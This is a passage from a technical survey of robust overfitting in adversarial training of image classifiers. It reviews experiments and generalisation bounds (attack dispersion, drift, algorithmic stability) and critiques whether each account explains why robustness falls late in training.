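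Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, compared the best epoch with the last of 200 for standard adversarial training:

| Dataset and network | Clean, best epoch | Clean, last epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.61% | 84.67% | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.38% | 87.04% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
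| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.94% | 56.39% | 24.84% | 19.80% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 45.29% | 48.70% | 17.29% | 14.19% |

With the extra epochs, robust accuracy fell by three to six points, while clean accuracy rose in every case. Early stopping therefore gives up some clean accuracy to avoid the loss of robustness.

### Training fresh models on frozen attacks

Tian and Mao looked for a change in the attack distribution at the time when robust overfitting begins. Their experiment has four steps:

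1. Run adversarial training and save the weights at a series of checkpoints.
2. Attack all the training and test images against the weights from one checkpoint, and keep the results fixed.
3. Train a new network on the frozen training images, starting from random weights. This is ordinary training with no further attacks, and it continues until the network makes no training errors.
4. Measure the new network's error on the frozen test images.

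The new network's test error measures how well a network can generalise from attacked training images to attacked test images when both attacks target the same old weights. It doesn't measure robustness, because none of the attacks target the new network itself. In the earlier notation, step 3 minimises $J(\theta_t, \phi)$ over the new weights $\phi$ while $\theta_t$ stays fixed.

Between checkpoints 80 and 120, the average test error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 19% to 48.99% on CIFAR-100. Robust overfitting began in the same period. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, both robust overfitting and the rise in error began earlier. The error there rose from 21.65% at checkpoint 20 to 38.52% at checkpoint 60. Tian and Mao repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

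The comparison dataset, MNIST, showed no robust overfitting. The new networks' test error there stayed low throughout, even with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

As another control, Tian and Mao varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using settings of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Stronger weight decay narrowed the gap between robust training error and robust test error, and the new networks' test error also fell. Removing weight decay increased both the gap and the new networks' test error.

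The exact size of the rise on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The PhD thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) gives 27.68% instead of 23.89% for checkpoint 120. In another CIFAR-10 experiment in the thesis, the error was 11.38% after 80 epochs of adversarial training, not 3.6%, and 24.89% after 200 epochs, so it still more than doubled. The error was 4.13% on clean images and 6.06% on adversarial images generated against an untrained network.

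In the thesis, the new network trained on attacks from epoch 200 had a wide gap between training and test error by about epoch 20 of its own training, and the gap barely changed when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. This network therefore had trouble generalising from early on, whereas an adversarially trained network loses robustness late in training.

### Local dispersion

Tian and Mao attribute the growing difficulty to *local dispersion*, which measures how far apart two attacks on the same image end up when they start from different random points. Let $Q_t(x+\rho)$ be the attacked image that PGD produces against the weights $\theta_t$ when it starts from $x+\rho$. Then

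$$\gamma_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\,\|Q_t(x+\rho) - Q_t(x+\rho')\|_2^2,$$

where $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are independent random changes drawn uniformly from within the budget.

In a linear model, PGD with enough steps reaches the same attacked image from every start, so the dispersion is zero. If a pixel value instead ends up 8 levels higher from half the starts and 8 levels lower from the other half, two attacks differ there by 16 levels half the time, and the pixel adds $\tfrac12 \times 16^2 = 128$ to the dispersion.

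High dispersion should make generalisation harder. If the training set contains one of two nearly identical photographs and the test set contains the other, a low-dispersion attack turns them into similar images, so what the network learns from one applies to the other. A high-dispersion attack can turn them into quite different images.

The paper turns this argument into a bound. Suppose a model's loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the image and never exceeds $B$. With probability at least $1-\tau$, the gap between its average loss on $m$ frozen training images and its expected loss on new ones is at most

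$$\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\gamma_t(x,y)]} \;+\; \frac{2\beta\sqrt d\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt m} \;+\; \frac{2B}{\sqrt m}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\tau)}{2}} + 1\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values. The bound is lower when the attack has less dispersion, the budget is smaller, or there are more training images. The proof assumes that each real image is a slightly noisy copy of a hidden image, and that noise within the budget never changes the hidden image's label. The expectation in the first term is over these hidden images.

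The bound changes in the right direction, but by far too little to explain the results. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ is about 1.74 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In one of Tian's plots, the average dispersion stays between roughly 0.12 and 0.22 during training. A rise from the lower value to the higher would increase the sum of the first two terms by about 6%, but the new networks' error at least doubled.

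The bound also covers only a model chosen before anyone sees the training images, but step 3 chooses the new network because it fits those images. The thesis states a stronger version that covers every model in a class at once, but this can't hold without some limit on how flexible the class is. With no attack and negligible noise, the terms containing $\beta$ disappear, and the remaining terms are close to zero for a large training set. But a flexible class can include a model with zero loss on the training images and a loss near $B$ on almost all others.

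The measurements are more informative than the bound. Tian and Mao estimated dispersion from 250 pairs of random starts per image. Dispersion rose during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, along with the new networks' error, but dispersion fell on MNIST.

They also found that as training went on, the attacked images moved closer to the originals and the angles between perturbations from different starts widened. On MNIST the angles widened too, but the perturbations shrank enough for dispersion to fall. Wider angles therefore don't reliably indicate that the attack distribution is becoming harder to learn.

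A short calculation shows what shrinking and spreading imply together. If $\delta$ is the perturbation from a random start, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_2^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\,\delta\|_2^2 + \tfrac12\gamma_t(x,y).$$

The left side is the mean squared size of the perturbation. The first term on the right is the squared size of the average perturbation, the part that doesn't depend on the start. If the left side falls while $\gamma_t$ rises, that term must shrink. For example, an attack that always changes two pixel values by $(8, 8)$ has a mean squared size of 128 and no dispersion. If the attack later produces $(8, 0)$ from half the starts and $(0, 8)$ from the rest, the mean squared size falls to 64 and the dispersion rises to 64. The average perturbation shrinks from $(8, 8)$ to $(4, 4)$.

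This suggests another reason the new networks struggle. The attack uses the correct label, so a consistent perturbation can serve as a clue to that label, as it probably did in Rivas and Frank's experiment with frozen attacks. At checkpoint 80, by the paper's figures, the new CIFAR-10 networks made about as few errors on attacked images as ordinary networks make on clean ones. If the shared part of the perturbation later shrinks, the clue may weaken and the error may rise. Tian and Mao instead conjecture that the decision boundary becomes more complicated as the model memorises attacked training images, and that PGD then finds different directions from nearby starting points.

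### Why the correlation doesn't establish a cause

The new networks' rising error could be a result of robust overfitting instead of a cause. The model attacked in step 2 was trained on the training images but not the test images. Late in training, it resists nearly all attacks on the training images but fails on about half the test images. The perturbations on the two sets may therefore differ systematically, even though the original photographs come from the same source. A new network trained on one set would then do badly on the other, and its error would rise as the attacked model overfitted.

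Tian and Mao treat the frozen training and test images as independent samples from the same attack distribution, but they aren't, because the attacked weights depend on the training set. A better control would make both frozen sets from images the attacked model was never trained on. If the new networks' error still rose, the attack distribution itself would have become harder to learn.

The weight-decay experiment doesn't establish a cause either, because weight decay changes the model, which determines both the robust gap and the attacks. The gap can also widen just because training error falls, without any loss of robust test accuracy, so explaining the gap doesn't necessarily explain robust overfitting.

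To test whether dispersion causes robust overfitting, an experiment would have to change the attack distribution without changing the learner's settings. For example, after the learning-rate drop, PGD could attack each image from several starts. One run would train on the result closest to the average perturbation, and another on the result farthest from it. Both runs would choose only among attacks with about the same loss, and would use the same learning rate, budget and weight decay. If dispersion is a cause, robust test accuracy should fall less in the first run, where the attacks are less dispersed.

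### Easy examples or hard ones

Other researchers have looked for the cause of robust overfitting in particular training images, and their results seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues attribute it to examples that have a low loss after the attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at attack budgets from 0 to 10/255. Small budgets produced mostly low-loss examples and no robust overfitting, while larger budgets produced a mixture of low-loss and high-loss examples and caused robust overfitting.

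They then removed examples from training according to their loss, at a fixed budget of 8/255. Substantial robust overfitting remained when they removed high-loss examples starting at about epoch 100, but removing low-loss examples starting at the beginning of training eliminated it. They also separated examples whose loss was already low before the learning-rate drop from those whose loss became low only afterwards, and the second group accounted for most of the robust overfitting.

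Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack becomes too weak for some images as the model grows more robust, and that training on these images does harm. But their successful intervention also stops the model from fitting an image closely, because an image whose loss falls below a threshold no longer contributes to the updates until its loss rises again. This works like early stopping applied to each image separately, so it could help even if low-loss images weren't especially harmful.

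Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, blame hard examples instead. They average each image's attacked loss over all $M$ epochs,

$$\bar L(x) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\bigl(\theta_i,\; x + A(x,y;\theta_i),\; y\bigr),$$

and rank the images by this average. The hardest images look unusual, and some are ambiguous or have the wrong label.

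In the main experiment, ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class. With PGD at 8/255, robust overfitting occurred as usual on a random selection of images, but not on the 10,000 easiest. On the 10,000 hardest, robust test accuracy was barely better than chance, and neither longer training nor different optimisers helped. Networks that trained on 10,000 hard images without attacks, or with FGSM, still learned something useful.

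This shows that the choice of images matters far more under PGD than in ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence about what happens late in a normal run. A training set of only unusual or mislabelled photographs represents the test set poorly, and a model could do badly on the test set for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues also found that discarding the hard images isn't the best remedy. They argue that some existing methods work by not fitting those images fully. One such method is Balaji and colleagues' individual budgets, which shrink when the model fails on an image.

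The two accounts measure loss differently, one as an average over training and the other at the current epoch, which removes much of the conflict. Suppose an image has a loss of 2.0 for the first 100 epochs and 0.1 for the next 100. Its average is 1.05, so it may rank as hard, but after epoch 100 its current loss is as low as that of an image that was always easy. The harmful examples could be hard images that the model has recently memorised. This would fit the finding that examples whose loss falls after the learning-rate drop matter most.

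If memorising hard images causes robust overfitting, removing high-loss examples from epoch 100 should help, because many hard images still have a high loss then. Yu and colleagues found that this did not cure it. Perhaps enough hard images to cause overfitting had already fallen below the cut-off, or had a moderate loss. A direct test would remove only images with a high average loss and a low current loss.

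### A learner that outpaces the attacker

Wang and colleagues suggest why memorisation would begin when the learning rate drops. They describe adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a learner. At a high learning rate, the learner can't fit the fine patterns that the attack adds, and robust accuracy stays about level. A lower learning rate lets it fit those patterns on the training images, but this doesn't help on new images.

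Their main experiment varied when the learning rate dropped. Robust overfitting began immediately after the drop, whenever it came, and didn't appear in runs without one. They also divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors of up to 20, and larger factors made robust overfitting worse. These experiments changed the learning rate directly, so they give stronger causal evidence than two curves that rise together.

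To test for memorisation, Wang and colleagues took attacked training images that the model had misclassified at epoch 60. Later versions of the model classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a learning-rate drop, but most of them correctly after one. The model was getting better at old attacks on its training images, so this isn't forgetting. There was no comparable improvement on test images.

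The proposed harm comes from non-robust features, which are fragile patterns like feature 2 in the two-feature example. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat-like pattern to a photograph of a dog. A model training at a low learning rate memorises the altered photograph as a dog and begins to associate the cat-like pattern with dogs. An attacker can then use this association to make the model misclassify a test photograph of a cat as a dog.

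This predicts that if the model often mistook attacked training images of dogs for cats before the drop, it will more often mistake attacked test images of cats for dogs afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes after the drop, and almost none without a drop.

They also added non-robust features to the training images, changing each image by up to 4/255 in a direction that lowered the loss, and then continued adversarial training for ten epochs. Larger changes reduced robust test accuracy more, and the damage was much greater with a learning-rate drop than without one. This doesn't show that non-robust features cause most robust overfitting on the original images.

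Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. When Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 0 to 20/255, robust overfitting increased, peaked near 10/255 and then decreased. They argue that a weak attack adds few fragile patterns, while a very strong one adds patterns that the model can't memorise. The number of PGD steps may matter less than the budget. Tian still found robust overfitting with three steps of 7/255 at a budget of 8/255, using the same attack for training and testing. Tian's thesis uses an argument based on algorithmic stability to attribute the problem partly to the sign function in PGD.

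If the learner becomes too strong after the drop, strengthening the attack then should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with budgets of 10/255, 12/255 and 16/255, using more PGD steps for the larger budgets. All three reduced robust overfitting, but 16/255 made the model less robust. At 12/255, the averaged weights reached more than 57% accuracy under 20-step PGD. This attack curriculum starts at the usual budget and exceeds it late in training to prevent memorisation, whereas the earlier curricula were meant to make the early epochs easier.

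Their method ReBAT doesn't use the stronger attack. It combines a smaller learning-rate drop with a penalty that keeps the current model's predictions close to those of its averaged weights. ReBAT++ adds the stronger attack. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, last epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.67% | 47.51% | 42.31% |
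| Standard with weight averaging | 84.94% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| TRADES | 82.89% | 48.09% | 46.40% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 80.62% | 50.09% | 49.85% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | – | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| ReBAT | 81.91% | 51.13% | 51.22% |
| ReBAT++ | 78.85% | 51.49% | 51.39% |

Weight averaging improved robust accuracy at the best epoch but didn't prevent the later fall, because overfitted weights eventually dominate the average. The method from Yu and colleagues, which perturbs the weights to raise the loss on low-loss examples instead of discarding data, almost eliminated the fall, as did ReBAT. Adding the stronger attack to ReBAT raised final robust accuracy by only 0.17 points and lowered clean accuracy by about three points, so most of the benefit came from restraining the learner.

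### Could a moving attack distribution connect these accounts?

These findings could describe parts of one process. While the learning rate is high, the weights keep changing, and the attack on a given photograph may differ considerably from one epoch to the next. A memorised perturbation soon becomes useless. After the learning rate drops, each update changes the weights less, so successive attacks on the same photograph may be more alike and easier to memorise. The model then reaches low loss on hard images that it couldn't fit before. Its decision boundary bends around them, and attacks from different random starts spread out.

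In this account, drift between epochs slows while dispersion within an epoch increases. Both can happen at once because drift compares attacks on different weights, while dispersion compares attacks on the same weights. Robust overfitting would begin because the attacks had become steadier over time, and the attack distribution would become harder to learn largely as a consequence. Checkpoints 80 and 120 are 40 epochs apart, which is too far to show which change came first.

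A simpler explanation is that a lower learning rate might let the model fit finer patterns, whether or not the attacks drift less. Adversarial training might then overfit because its attacks supply so many patterns that don't generalise. Measuring how similar each photograph's perturbations are from one epoch to the next, before and after the learning rate drops, would show whether the attacks become steadier.

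An experiment could test whether steadier attacks also cause the overfitting by training two copies of a model and lowering the learning rate of only one. Each attack on the low-rate copy would start from the high-rate copy's perturbations and adapt them with a few PGD steps against the low-rate copy. A control run would use the same number of PGD steps but start from the low-rate copy's own previous perturbations. If robust overfitting shrank only when the starting perturbations kept changing, and training attacks were equally strong in both runs, then steadier attacks would be part of the cause.

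## What theory says drift costs the final model

Several groups have tried to prove how much a moving attack distribution can harm the finished model. Their results are generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on a model's loss on new images. On CIFAR-10, a bound's value is informative only if it is below 2.3, the loss of a model that gives all ten classes the same probability. For deep networks, most of the bounds in this section are far higher. A bound that high can still be useful if it identifies what makes the loss rise, because experiments can check that.

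### Adding up the drift

Shi and Liu treat the attack distributions at successive training steps as a time series. They measure drift with the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance, which is how far attacked images must move on average to turn one distribution into the next. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value. If half the images stay the same and half change by 4/255, the distance between the distributions is at most 2/255.

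Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the training images attacked against $\theta_{t-1}$ and the same images attacked against $\theta_t$. Let $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ be the robust risk, and let $\hat J(\theta_t, \theta_{t+1})$ be the average loss of the updated weights on training images attacked against the old ones. After $T$ steps on $n$ training images, with probability at least $1-\tau$,

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta_T) \le \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat J(\theta_t,\theta_{t+1}) + \frac{C}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\Delta_t + \mathfrak{R}_n + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\tau)}{2n}}.$$

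The first term is the average of the losses that the updates were meant to reduce. The second adds up the drift, and its constant $C$ is larger if small changes to an image can greatly affect the loss. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the worst-case losses of the available models can match random signs on the training images. A very flexible class of models can match them well, so its training loss is a poor predictor of its loss on new images. The last term allows for an unlucky training set, and $M$ is the highest possible loss.

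The factor $t$ gives late drift more weight. After each update, the new attack can raise the loss by at most $C$ times the drift, and the next update lowers the loss or leaves it the same. The final training loss is therefore at most $\hat J(\theta_t, \theta_{t+1})$ plus $C$ times all the drift after that update. This holds for every starting point $t$, and the bound averages over them. In a run of 100 steps, a shift of size $D$ at step 10 counts only for the ten starting points before it, so it adds $0.1CD$ to the bound. The same shift at step 90 adds $0.9CD$.

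This weighting comes from the averaging. If the argument starts from the last update alone, the final training loss is at most $\hat J(\theta_{T-1}, \theta_T) + C\Delta_T$, which doesn't include any earlier drift. One can also measure the final training loss directly, by attacking the training images, instead of estimating it from drift. Shi and Liu's proof includes a simpler bound on the robust risk that uses this loss, the complexity term and the sampling term, and has no drift term.

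The drift term therefore limits the final training loss but doesn't affect the gap between training and test robustness. It can't explain robust overfitting, in which the training loss keeps falling.

The proof assumes that the attack finds the worst case, that every update lowers the average loss over the whole attacked training set, and that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate. PGD only approximates the worst case. An update on one small batch can easily raise the loss on the rest of the training set. The usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, and the limit on how fast a given network's output changes can be very high.

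The bound is numerically uninformative. If just one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values moves from one edge of the budget to the other, the distance for that image is 16/255, or 0.063. If this happens to every image between one epoch and the next, the drift term over 120 epochs is 3.8, even with $C = 1$ and each epoch counted as a single step. If it happens at every weight update, of which there are about 47,000, the term is about 1,470.

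### Counting every attacked image

The model trains on $nT$ attacked images, but the complexity and sampling terms above shrink only as $n$ grows. To use all $nT$ images, Shi and Liu apply a forecasting theorem by Kuznetsov and Mohri that allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. The theorem uses two new quantities.

*Discrepancy* measures how badly the earlier attack distributions can mislead about the final one:

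$$\operatorname{disc} = \sup_\theta\Bigl(J(\theta_T,\theta) - \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}J(\theta_t,\theta)\Bigr).$$

This measure of drift is the largest amount by which any possible model $\theta$'s loss on the final attacks exceeds its average loss on the earlier ones. Shi and Liu prove that it is no larger than the drift term in their first bound.

*Sequential Rademacher complexity* adapts the ordinary kind to data that depend on the past. Ordinary Rademacher complexity fixes the images, flips a coin for each one, and asks how well the best model's losses can match the flips. In the sequential version, each image may depend on the earlier flips:

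$$\mathfrak{R}^{\text{seq}}_T = \sup_z\, \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Bigl[\sup_f \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sigma_t\, f\bigl(z_t(\sigma_0,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here each $\sigma_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $f$ is a model's loss. There is one possible first image, two possible second images, four possible third images and so on, and $z$ is the arrangement of these images that makes the signs easiest to match. This branching structure suits adversarial training because each attack depends on weights that earlier images helped to set.

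The resulting bound keeps the average training loss and the drift term. Its other terms shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{nT}$, but for a fully connected network with $L$ layers the largest of them is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\log nT)^{3L+1}}{nT}}.$$

With 50,000 images and 47,000 updates, this is about 0.01 for one layer, almost 1 for two layers and nearly 100 for three, before multiplying by any constants.

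The faster rate also seems to depend on counting a photograph as new evidence each time training reuses it. If the budget is zero, there is no attack and no drift, and the bound approaches the average training loss as training goes on, even if the training set contains only one photograph. This would imply that a network trained for long enough on a single picture of a cat classifies every new photograph correctly, which is false. The rate can hold only if each step uses new photographs, but standard adversarial training reuses the same ones.

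### Does the drift term explain curricula?

Shi and Liu use the drift term to explain why attack curricula help. Suppose the budget at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, and attacked images reach the edge of the budget, so that they are about $\varepsilon_t$ away from the originals. The distance between successive attack distributions must then lie between $|\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}|$ and $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1}$. Shi and Liu write it as $\varepsilon_t + k_{t-1}\varepsilon_{t-1}$, where $k_{t-1}$ is between $-1$ and 1. With a constant budget, $k = -1$ means that the attacks haven't moved, and $k = 1$ means that they have moved as far as possible. Without $C$, the drift term becomes

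$$\varepsilon_T + \frac{k_0\varepsilon_0}{T} + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl[(t+1)k_t + t\bigr]\varepsilon_t.$$

If $k_t$ is above $-t/(t+1)$, the bracket is positive and a smaller budget at that step reduces the sum. If $k_t$ is lower, a larger budget reduces the sum. Shi and Liu found that $k_t$ fell gradually during most of their training runs, and concluded that the budget should start small and grow.

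The experiments compared standard adversarial training with friendly training, which stops each attack soon after the model makes a mistake. Both methods trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 120 epochs, with up to 20 PGD steps per attack. Friendly training kept the attacked images closer to the originals early on and had a lower drift term for both networks on both datasets.

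A small early budget limits how far the attacks can move, but the bound gives early movement little weight. If the attacks drift at a constant speed, the first fifth of training contributes only 4% of the drift term. Even if they drift ten times as fast during that fifth as during the rest of training, it contributes 29%.

Raising the budget also causes drift, because the distance between successive distributions can't be less than the change in budget. A linear ramp over all of training adds at least half the final budget to the drift term, while one over the first fifth adds at least a tenth of the final budget. The bound therefore favours short ramps, but RobustLT's best results came from ramps lasting up to 80% of training.

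The argument for a larger budget late in training holds only if $k_t$ falls below $-t/(t+1)$. With a constant budget, this happens at step 99 only if the attacks move by less than 1% of the budget in one step, and the condition becomes stricter with every step. The calculation also treats $k_t$ as given when choosing the budgets, although the budgets affect how far the attacks move.

Friendly training violates the assumption that the attack finds the worst case. The proof of the first bound still works, because it needs a worst-case attack only at the end. But if the last training attack is friendly, the drift term must also include the jump from that attack to the full-strength one, at full weight. The average training loss is also lower simply because the attacks were weaker.

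Friendly training has a smaller drift term, but it wasn't more robust in Addepalli and colleagues' comparison at 8/255. A better test of the theory would be to train many models with different schedules but the same final attack, then check whether the drift term predicts their final robust accuracy better than simpler measures such as the average budget.

### A gap that grows with training time

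Algorithmic stability directly limits the gap between training and test loss. If two training runs make the same random choices on training sets that differ in one photograph, then the closer their final weights are, the lower the limit on the gap.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, calculate how fast the runs can separate. In ordinary training with a smooth, convex loss, the runs separate only when a step uses the photograph that differs. Adversarial training can also separate them on a shared photograph, because slightly different weights can produce very different attacks, as happened when $w_2$ changed sign in the two-feature example.

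The formal version uses the inequality behind Sitawarin and colleagues' SAT. However close the weights are, the gradients of the worst-case loss can differ by $2L_z\varepsilon$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the image. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate $\eta$, the expected gap after $T$ steps is at most

$$\eta T\left(2LL_z\varepsilon + \frac{2L^2}{n}\right).$$

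$L$ is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights. The second term in the brackets applies to ordinary training and shrinks as the training set grows. The first term comes from the attack, and more data doesn't reduce it.

Xiao and colleagues combine this with a bound on how well training minimises the loss. If $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, the total excess risk is at most

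$$2LL_z\varepsilon\,\eta T + \frac{2L^2\eta T}{n} + \frac{D^2}{\eta T} + L^2\eta.$$

Longer training reduces the third term but increases the first two, so the total has a minimum at

$$T^* = \frac{D}{\eta\sqrt{2LL_z\varepsilon + 2L^2/n}}.$$

They suggest that robust overfitting begins when the attack's term becomes dominant. This leads to a testable prediction that quadrupling the budget should halve the best stopping time, if that term is much larger than the one for ordinary training and the constants stay the same.

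To test how the budget affects overfitting, Xiao and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate of 0.01 at budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The fall was close to linear in $T$ at the smallest budget and closer to $\sqrt T$ at larger ones. They also prove that for some losses of the type they study, the weights must separate by at least an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\eta\sqrt T$, but they don't prove that the worst-case loss of a real network is one of those losses.

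The explanation fits poorly with when robust overfitting starts under the usual learning-rate schedule. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With 100 epochs at 0.1, 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001, about 95% of this sum comes before the first drop. But robust overfitting typically starts after that drop, when the bound is growing ten times more slowly.

Deep networks don't have convex losses, and ReLU networks aren't smooth. Xiao and colleagues prove a similar bound for non-convex losses, but only for learning rates that shrink at least as fast as $1/t$. The constants are also unknown and must hold for all possible weights. Even if $L$ and $L_z$ are both 1, which is probably far too low, the bound exceeds 2.3 after about nine epochs at a learning rate of 0.01.

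Their account of weight averaging has a similar limitation. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap, because the bound on the distance between the two runs grows steadily from zero. Researchers normally use an exponential moving average, which covers only recent steps, when the distance may already be close to its final value. The theorem therefore doesn't explain most of the benefit of that method.

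The same argument applies to a changing budget, although Xiao and colleagues don't use it this way. If step $t$ has learning rate $\eta_t$ and budget $\varepsilon_t$, the attack's term becomes $2LL_z\sum_t \eta_t\varepsilon_t$. Under the usual learning-rate schedule, raising the budget steadily over the first 100 epochs cuts this term by nearly half. The early epochs get most of the weight in this term but very little in Shi and Liu's bound. Training on a tiny budget throughout would shrink the term even more, but the model would have a small gap mainly because it wasn't robust on the training images either.

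### How far the attack moves when the weights move

The term $2L_z\varepsilon$ depends on the budget but not on the attack. In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Tian and Mao (2025) point out that it is the same for every rule that stays within the budget, however well or badly the rule attacks. To tell attacks apart, they measure how far an attack moves when the weights change. They call this *expansiveness*:

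$$q_c = \sup_{(x,y)}\;\sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c}\frac{\|A(x,y;\theta)-A(x,y;\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}.$$

This is the largest drift per unit of weight change, ignoring weight changes of size $c$ or less. In the two-feature example, the ratio is unlimited at $c = 0$, because the attack jumps by 1.0 when $w_2$ changes sign, however little $w_2$ moves. With $c = 0.1$, this jump gives a ratio of at most 10.

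PGD has unlimited expansiveness at $c = 0$ because it uses only the sign of the gradient. If a gradient value changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the attack's step reverses completely. An attack that uses the gradient itself would barely change.

For a smooth but non-convex loss, and learning rates of at most $1/\beta$, Tian and Mao prove that the two runs' weights separate by no more than

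$$\frac{2L}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(2 + \frac{q_cL_z}{\beta}\right)^t$$

on average, where $\beta$ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights. The limit shrinks as $1/n$ if everything else stays fixed, which Xiao and colleagues' bound doesn't do. But it at least doubles with every step. With 50,000 images and $L = \beta = 1$, the resulting bound on the gap passes 2.3 after 15 updates even without an attack, and one epoch has about 390.

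If the loss is strongly convex, which it isn't for deep networks, and $q_c$ is small enough, the limit no longer grows with training time. This requirement is much like Perdomo and colleagues' condition for retraining to converge, since both keep the data from changing too much when the weights change.

When sign-based PGD is also the test attack, the bound on the gap approaches a constant above zero as the training set grows. This constant can be as high as $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$ times the rate at which the loss changes with the image, where $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The constant rises as the two runs' weights get closer, which Tian and Mao interpret as a tension between stability and the size of the attack. The rise is probably an artefact of the proof, which allows for the largest possible difference between attacks whenever the weights are very close, even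 though identical weights would produce identical attacks.

Their experiments are more useful than the bound. They replaced the sign function with $\tanh(\gamma x)$, which is close to the sign function when $\gamma$ is large but changes more gradually when $\gamma$ is small. They ran adversarial training for 200 epochs with ten-step attacks at 8/255. Smaller values of $\gamma$ reduced the gap between training and test error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. When tested with its own attack, the CIFAR-10 model showed the usual robust overfitting at $\gamma = 10^5$ but not at $\gamma = 10$. Training on the unmodified gradient also kept the gap small.

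Models trained on these smoother attacks often failed under sign-based PGD even on their training images, so their small gaps between training and test error came with high error on both sets.

The smoother attacks may have been too weak. Suppose a gradient value is 0.001. With $\gamma = 10$, $\tanh(\gamma x)$ is about 0.01, so a PGD step of 2 levels moves the pixel by only 0.02 levels. Ten such steps move it 0.2 levels, out of a budget of 8. Lowering $\gamma$ would then bring adversarial training close to ordinary training, where overfitting is rarely a problem. This would also explain why accuracy on unaltered images improved.

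Another experiment compared attacks whose steps ranged from changing only the pixel value with the largest gradient to changing every value by the same amount, as the sign function does. The gap tended to grow toward the sign-function end and exceeded 30 percentage points for nearly all the attacks beyond the single-value end. Differences in attack strength may again explain this, since sign-based PGD was the strongest of these attacks and ten steps of the single-value attack can change at most ten of the 3,072 values.

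An experiment could separate the effect of smoothness from that of strength by rescaling the smooth attack until it raises the training loss as much as sign-based PGD does. If the generalisation gap still shrank, expansiveness would be a likely cause. Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may not explain poor generalisation.

### Updating the attack more slowly

Free adversarial training changes the attack by one step per weight update instead of running a complete new attack. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) uses algorithmic stability to compare the two methods.

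One paper proves a smaller upper bound on the generalisation gap for free training than for the standard method, and attributes the difference to free training's simultaneous updates. The analysis allows losses that are neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation, which is closer to deep network training. In experiments on standard image datasets, free training also had a smaller gap over a similar number of iterations. Applying simultaneous updates to TRADES reduced its gap too.

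A smaller upper bound on the generalization gap doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, and a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a more robust model. Cheng and colleagues derive a comparable bound for single-step training, which can suffer catastrophic overfitting. A model that collapses this way to 0% accuracy under PGD on both training and test images has no gap. Free training may have a smaller gap because it fits the attacked training images less closely. Comparing the methods at the same robust training accuracy would show whether free training's simultaneous updates improve robustness on new images.

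### The learning rate, curvature and noise

None of these stability results explains why robust overfitting starts after the learning rate drops. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, use a PAC-Bayesian bound to address the timing. This kind of bound covers the average risk over a distribution of weights instead of one finished model. Because training uses random batches, repeated runs would produce a spread of possible weights at step $t$, which they call $Q_t$. With probability at least $1-\tau$,

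$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q_t}[\mathcal{R}(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q_t}[\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\theta)] + \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t\,\|\,P)}{b} + \frac{bM^2}{8n} + \frac{\log(1/\tau)}{b}.$$

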